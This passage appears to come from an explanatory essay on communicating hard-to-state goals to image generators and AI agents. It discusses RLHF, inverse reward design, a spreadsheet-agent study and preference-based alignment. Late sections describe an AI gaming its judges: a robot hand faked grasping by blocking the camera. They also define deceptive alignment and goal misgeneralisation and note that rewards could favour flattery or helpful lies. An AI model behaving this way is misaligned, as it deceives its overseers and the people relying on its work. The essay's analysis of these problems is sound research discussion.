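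Participants rated the combined method 6.2 out of 7 on average for supporting gradual refinement, compared with 5.8 for drawing and 4.8 for text. When both drawing and text were available, their choice depended on the task. To add an object, 27 of the 30 used both, typically to show where it should go and what it should be. To add a pattern, 18 used only drawing. They relied more on text to change shapes, since typing "double-decker bus" is easier than drawing one.

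Some participants gave the same instruction twice, once in each form, because they weren't sure the system had understood the first. A tool could prevent this by showing its interpretation ("move the dog to the left of the bench") before making the edit.

The system turned every drawing into a written description before the image model made the edit, so the benefit came from sparing people the writing, not from giving the model a more exact instruction. An arrow that ends at a precise spot may reach the model as "further left". A tool that passes on the coordinates could do better.

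Nobody rated the finished pictures, so the study can't show whether drawing produced better edits or only easier ones. The pen and mouse may also explain part of the difference in speed.

All the participants had design experience, which matters little for drawing an arrow or circling a face but much more for drawing a recognisable golden retriever. One participant said they would type the breed's name instead because the AI knows what it looks like. Even in this group, only 12 used a stylus at least occasionally in their work. Some worried that the system would misread their handwriting, and one complained that "switching tools costs time and changes your mental model".

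Masks take almost no skill to use, but they show only where a change should happen, so the user still has to say what the change is. Sliders let the user set how much of something they want, but somebody has to decide beforehand what each slider controls. Li and colleagues describe earlier design tools that avoid this by having one slider change several properties at once, then using the person's choice to determine what the next slider should cover.

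### Reference pictures and what comes with them

A reference picture can convey things that no reasonable prompt could, such as the face of the club's founder or the exact look of its old enamel badge. But the picture can't show which of its features the user cares about. If the volunteer uploads a photograph of last month's walk for its cheerful mood, the tool may also copy the rain, the red jackets and the car park.

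Even a well-chosen reference can override other wishes, as it did when Dorfman and colleagues' editor began to undo earlier edits.

One simple remedy is for the tool to ask what to take from the picture, with buttons for colours, style, layout and people. Another is for the user to upload several pictures that share the wanted feature and differ in everything else. Three cheerful photographs, one on a beach, one in a wood and one in a town, make it much clearer that the setting doesn't matter.

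To measure unwanted copying, a builder can choose 20 references and list five features in each that a user would not want copied. The builder then generates ten pictures with each reference and ten without it, using the same prompt, and has people or a vision model count the listed features. If red jackets appear in 4% of the pictures without the reference and 60% of those with it, the tool is copying them. Repeating the test with an instruction such as "use only the colours" shows whether the instruction reduces the copying.

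### Humming and samples

A user with a tune in mind can hum it, much as they might sketch a picture. Humming conveys the order of the notes, their rhythm and roughly their pitch, but not the instruments or the style, so it works best with a short prompt such as "for solo cello". Like sketching, it takes some skill, and a tool that follows an untrained voice too closely will reproduce the mistakes.

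A recorded sample is more like a reference picture. It conveys the sound of an instrument or a recording very precisely, but it also includes the tempo, the melody and the singer's voice. The remedies for reference pictures apply to recorded samples too.

Picking works less well for sound, since nine 30-second clips take four and a half minutes to hear, and four rounds would take 18 minutes. Offering two or three short clips per round is more practical. Li and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to music, but they tested it only on pictures. The other experiments with picking and drawing also used still images, so the advice here is inferred rather than tested.

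### Matching the input to the wish

| What the user wants to convey | Best input | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: the family further left, facing the hill | An arrow or rough sketch | How things look up close |
| A change in one place | A mask and a few words | How the new part should blend in |
| Style | A choice between versions, or several references | Which features of a reference to copy |
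| Identity: the club's own dog | Photographs of it | Pose, setting and lighting |
| Mood: welcoming to beginners | A choice between versions | Why the user prefers one |
| Degree: slightly greener | A slider | Everything the slider doesn't control |
| Exact value: a colour code or the club's name | Typing it | Where it should go |
| A familiar object: a golden retriever | Its name | Which individual, and where |
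| A tune | Humming or playing it | Instruments and style |

The rows on layout and familiar objects have the most direct support, from the study by Park and colleagues. The picking experiments support the rows on style and mood only indirectly, because they measured overall likeness or satisfaction. The other rows follow from what each kind of input can convey. The specificity crossover suggests that exact values belong in a text field or a form.

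Most jobs need inputs from several rows of the table. The volunteer could choose among nine icons with different subjects, then draw an arrow to bring the family forward and type the club's name. To decide which inputs to put on the screen, a builder can give a few dozen users all of them, ask what each edit was for, and record which input they tried first and whether they had to switch. If users try to move things by typing, then give up and draw, the pen is probably too hard to find.

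## Applying the findings to other goals that are hard to state

Suppose the hiking-club volunteer asks an AI agent to "tidy up the membership list" in a spreadsheet. The volunteer would recognise a good list, but hasn't said whether the two entries for J. Smith are the same person or what to do with members who haven't paid. The agent has to settle both questions, just as the image generator had to choose what kind of hill to draw.

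Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, work on a general version of this problem. A system optimises whatever someone stated or scored, which is only a stand-in for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a true reward function, r\*, that scores every outcome by how much the designer would like it. Because r\* is too complex to write down exactly, the agent maximises a proxy, r̂. A prompt-adherence score is one such proxy.

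### Learning a goal that nobody has defined

A backflip is easy to recognise and hard to define. A person also can't demonstrate one to a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on such tasks by asking people to compare short video clips:

1. The robot moves, at first randomly, and the software picks out pairs of clips one or two seconds long.
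2. A person chooses the better clip of each pair, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network learns to give every moment a predicted reward, so that the clips people prefer have higher totals. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as image preference models.
4. The robot practises whatever earns a higher predicted reward, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

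*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a goal that someone has written down badly. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't mention it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote, w\* the one she meant, and M̃ the setting she had in mind. The robot assumes that:

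P(w̃ given w\* and M̃) ∝ exp(β × expected true score of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. M̃ contains no lava, so a w\* that penalizes lava and a w\* that ignores it fit her reward function equally well. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether lava is harmful. Suppose a shortcut across the lava scores 10 points if lava is harmless and loses 90 if it isn't. A cautious robot would instead take a detour that scores 8 either way.

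Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are. The same reasoning would help with prompts. If the volunteer wrote "no text" while thinking of an app icon, a tool that later makes a poster from the same instructions shouldn't leave out the date of the walk. In tests in small simulated worlds, the method did much better than literal obedience. Such a robot might be too cautious to do anything useful in a place where nearly everything is new.

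Assistance games, proposed in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, assume this uncertainty from the start. A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences.

The standard game thus assumes that people know their own goals, just as most simulated users of image tools know theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a variant in which the person doesn't know the goal at first either. That is closer to the volunteer's situation, but it still assumes a fixed goal to discover.

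### Capable models that are hard to steer

The copying test for pictures has a counterpart for text. Vafa and colleagues had five language models from 2024 rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. They showed 62 people an original headline and its rewrite, and gave them five tries to get the same model to reproduce the rewrite. Participants couldn't use any word that appeared only in the rewrite, which kept them from simply telling the model to repeat it.

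Across 118 goal headlines, raters said they would be very satisfied with the result only 17% of the time. The last try was closer to the goal than the first about half the time, the rate expected by chance. So people couldn't reliably get the models to write headlines that the models were able to write.

The ban on words makes the test harsher than ordinary writing, where someone who wants the word "plummets" can type it. They can also correct a headline by hand, which few people can do with a picture. With 118 comparisons, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. The result supports the claim that capability and steerability are separate in text too, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is for people writing their own headlines with current models.

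Spreadsheets are closer to the volunteer's membership list. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use an agent to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. Three had trouble turning their goals into instructions. They typed broad requests and left out the assumptions and constraints that should have governed the work, so the agent chose for them. Five were reluctant to correct a step because they couldn't predict what else would change.

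The researchers then built an agent called PISTA, which pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used, and the user can ask about the step, edit it or try another branch. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
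| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. People understood the work better and typed less, but the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Participants also said they trusted PISTA more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues see the extra trust as well founded because people developed it by following each step. But when nearly half the requirements are still unmet, less checking could do harm.

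Like a copying test, this study gave people a fixed goal. A financial expert had confirmed that the tasks were unambiguous, so only the warehouse sessions provide evidence about wishes that users leave unstated.

Programmers who work by prompting report similar trouble. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and observed 14 developers building a small application. Of those surveyed, 88.8% said they at least occasionally changed the wording of a prompt without knowing what helped, including 26.7% who did so often. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since 82.8% often broke complex tasks into smaller prompts. Their guesswork resembles the blind rewriting in the image study, except that these respondents could see the results and still couldn't tell which change had worked.

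The developers moved their plans and their team's conventions into files that the agent reads every time, a remedy that image users mostly lack. A convention that seems too obvious to mention, like the club's green leaflets, then has to be written down only once. However, Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 such files in which over 99% had at least one recognised weakness.

### Scores and majority guesses

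Adherence scores miss whatever the user left out of the prompt, and any check written in advance misses whatever its writer left out. A program can pass every test and still break a rule that nobody thought to test. Preference scores have a further weakness outside media, where the rater may not be able to tell good work from bad. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that raters who lack expertise judge answers by fluency, confidence and length. Training a model on those ratings then rewards legal answers that sound right, whether or not they are correct.

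Even people who are able to judge the results may reward the wrong thing when they choose. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of preferring flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. The volunteer who likes an attractive but unsuitable peak makes a similar mistake, but can discover it by looking at the icon on a phone, whereas someone who likes a flattering assessment of their business plan may not find out until the business fails.

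In principle, AI tools outside media can also default to what most people want. Kazeev and Phan note that standard RLHF largely treats disagreement between raters as noise and averages it away. If most users want incomplete spreadsheet rows deleted, an agent trained this way could delete rows that a club treasurer needs to account for every payment, and the treasurer may never notice. This is an inference from how the training works. No experiment described here measured how much this affects users with minority preferences outside media.

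Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising their own authority over what the system should do. In the first role, a rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong. In the second, the disagreement may suggest that the fact is uncertain. In the third, averaging overrules someone who was entitled to a say.

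### Asking, and goals that take shape

Questions are more useful when mistakes do more harm, so an agent should ask some questions that would waste the user's time in an image tool. Suppose a tool is 95% sure what the user wants, a right result is worth 10 points, and having to answer a question takes away 1 point. If a wrong icon is worth 0, asking gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, which is less than the point it takes away, so the tool should just draw. If an agent is about to delete records permanently and a mistake would lose 200 points, asking gains 0.05 × 210 = 10.5 points, so the agent should ask.

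PISTA pauses only at changes and decisions that matter later, because people in the warehouse sessions found that very small steps disrupted their work. Before it starts, it lists the choices it has inferred, such as how to treat missing values, and lets the user edit them. Nine of the 16 participants used the list, and several said it helped them catch problems they would have missed. The study didn't test the list separately from the other features.

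Choosing questions by a formula has had mixed results in training robots, as it has with image tools. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. They would have preferred to choose clips by how useful they expected the answers to be, but left that to later work.

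People also form goals as they go when they use tools other than generative media. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, so a system that satisfies a preference may also have produced it. Image tools can steer undecided users in this way, but an assistant that someone consults every day for years could influence their career or politics.

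The spreadsheet study gives weaker evidence that people explore. Fifteen of the 16 participants used PISTA's branches, and one liked being able to try two approaches and compare them. But PISTA creates a branch automatically when an edit changes later calculations, so some of them may only have been correcting mistakes.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A person can take in a whole picture in a few seconds, but an agent's work may run to thousands of lines. Only 25% of the people in the programming survey said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one of the 116 said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. This shows that looking at the result is a much weaker safeguard for code than for an icon. It doesn't show that AI-written code is worse than code people write, because programmers miss bugs in that too and the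 survey didn't compare the two.

About half of programmers with eight or more years of experience said they read every line, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less experience. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the people least able to spot faults are also the least likely to look for them.

Spreadsheet cells show results and hide the formulas behind them. Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which up to 27% of agents' failures damaged the underlying data while the result still looked correct. They also cite a finding that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead users, so having users approve a plan in advance doesn't fully solve the problem.

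Picking the best of nine icons works because the other eight do no harm. An agent that has already emailed the members or deleted their records can't offer nine versions to choose from. How the agent got the result may also matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* deals with rewards that depend only on the outcome. Such rewards suit a picture, because the volunteer doesn't mind how it was made, but the volunteer might mind a great deal if an agent checked the membership list by telephoning everyone on it.

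A tool's output may also affect people who don't use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps doctors take notes. A mistake in the notes could affect the patient's treatment, so the doctor's satisfaction is an incomplete measure of success, even if the doctor got exactly the notes they wanted.

Some users can't recognise a good result at all, and learning from comparisons depends on this ability. One of OpenAI's early robots, trained this way to grasp an object, instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped the human judges see depth. Showing the formulas behind a spreadsheet similarly helps users judge the result, but no such aid will let an ordinary patient judge a complicated diagnosis.

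Kazeev and Phan would score such work by later outcomes, for example whether the patient recovers. This avoids relying on a rater's impression, but it is slow. They also point out that it could reward helpful lies, since exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade patients to keep taking it. They therefore require honesty however good the outcome of a lie might be.

The biggest difference is the cause of failure. When a picture is wrong, the tool has usually misinterpreted the goal, lacked information about it or been unable to draw it. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that pursue a different goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that happened to match the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because that serves some other goal.

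Longer prompts and clarifying questions don't fix a system that pursues a different goal, because it may already represent the user's goal accurately. A copying test could also miss the problem, since such a system might still reproduce a headline perfectly. The findings about image tools therefore apply to how people communicate a goal to a system, and much less to whether the system will pursue it.

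The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. The robot hand failed because it had learned to earn approval, not because it had misread an instruction. Image models that drift towards bright colours during preference training do something similar, with milder consequences.

### Are preferences the right target?

So far, success has meant giving people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether this should be the aim. They describe a "preferentist" approach with four assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

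*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single reward number ranks every pair of options, while people find some options impossible to compare. In the backflip method, when a person marked two clips as incomparable, the software left that pair out of the training data, but the reward network still gave both clips a number and so ranked them. This hardly matters for a backflip, but it would matter for someone choosing between two careers.

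They also object that preferences change. When preferences change through learning, a system could aim for what the person would want if better informed. When they change through drift, deliberate choice or adapting to bad circumstances, it isn't obvious whether the earlier or later preference should count.

They propose instead that a system be aligned with standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. On their account, a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about the user, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and respects other people's interests. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, not what they would want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

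Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in narrow settings where people can readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Designing an icon is surely another such setting. They expect preferences learned in one setting to carry over badly to others. A small example is the volunteer who loves stormy photographs but needs a cheerful icon.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends learning from comparisons by drawing on a debate in political philosophy about whether reformers must first describe a perfectly just society. Pattison thinks they needn't, and that RLHF shows why, because developers make models better by comparing outputs and reducing known harms without agreeing on an ideal. In the 2026 journal version, Pattison concludes that preference-based alignment has "a robust normative foundation".

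The second-best option may not be the one that looks most like the ideal. Suppose the ideal icon is a family on a green hill, but the model can't draw families. An empty green hill keeps more of the ideal, but a friendly drawing of boots might serve the club better. Comparing the two icons directly would reveal this, even though the boots are further from the ideal.

Comparisons also suit people with unformed goals, because they have no ideal to refer to. But fixation is a problem for Pattison's view, because making small improvements works only if someone occasionally offers a very different option. Pattison accepts that ideals may still matter for long-term planning, for positive duties and across cultures.

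Kazeev and Phan agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target, but they distrust negotiation because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. They propose a minimum standard that no preference can override. The system should be competent while staying accurate, honest and respectful of the law. Beyond that standard, it can adapt to different users.

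This leaves a gap when goals are hard to state. Competence means solving the user's problem, and Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure success. If the volunteer hasn't formed a goal, the floor rules out lying to them but doesn't determine what to draw. Preferences therefore remain a reasonable target for media tools, if they are this user's preferences for this job. The case against targeting preferences is much stronger for an assistant that gives advice over many years, because the user may prefer the flattering answer every time.

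### Will better models close the gap?

Better models have already narrowed the gap by drawing more of what users describe and by working out or looking up missing details. Users who know what they want and can say it can reasonably expect further improvement.

Ziems and colleagues are less optimistic about the rest. They say that two old difficulties in designing AI tools remain even though models have improved: uncertainty about what the system can do and the complexity of what it produces. Greater capability may even make them worse, since users have to keep revising their idea of what is possible.

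People also give better models bigger jobs. Suppose a tool makes ten choices for the user when it designs an icon and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. A later model gets each choice right 99% of the time, but the user now asks it for a whole app, which involves 100 choices. It gets all 100 right about 37% of the time, so the user is almost as likely as before to find something wrong, even though the model makes a tenth as many mistakes per choice.

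A user who can correct one mistake at a time is better off than this suggests, but the example shows why a falling error rate doesn't guarantee that users get what they want. Accuracy also doesn't help with a choice the user hasn't made yet. Faster drafts and better alternatives would help the volunteer decide, and those depend on the tool's design as well as the model's strength.
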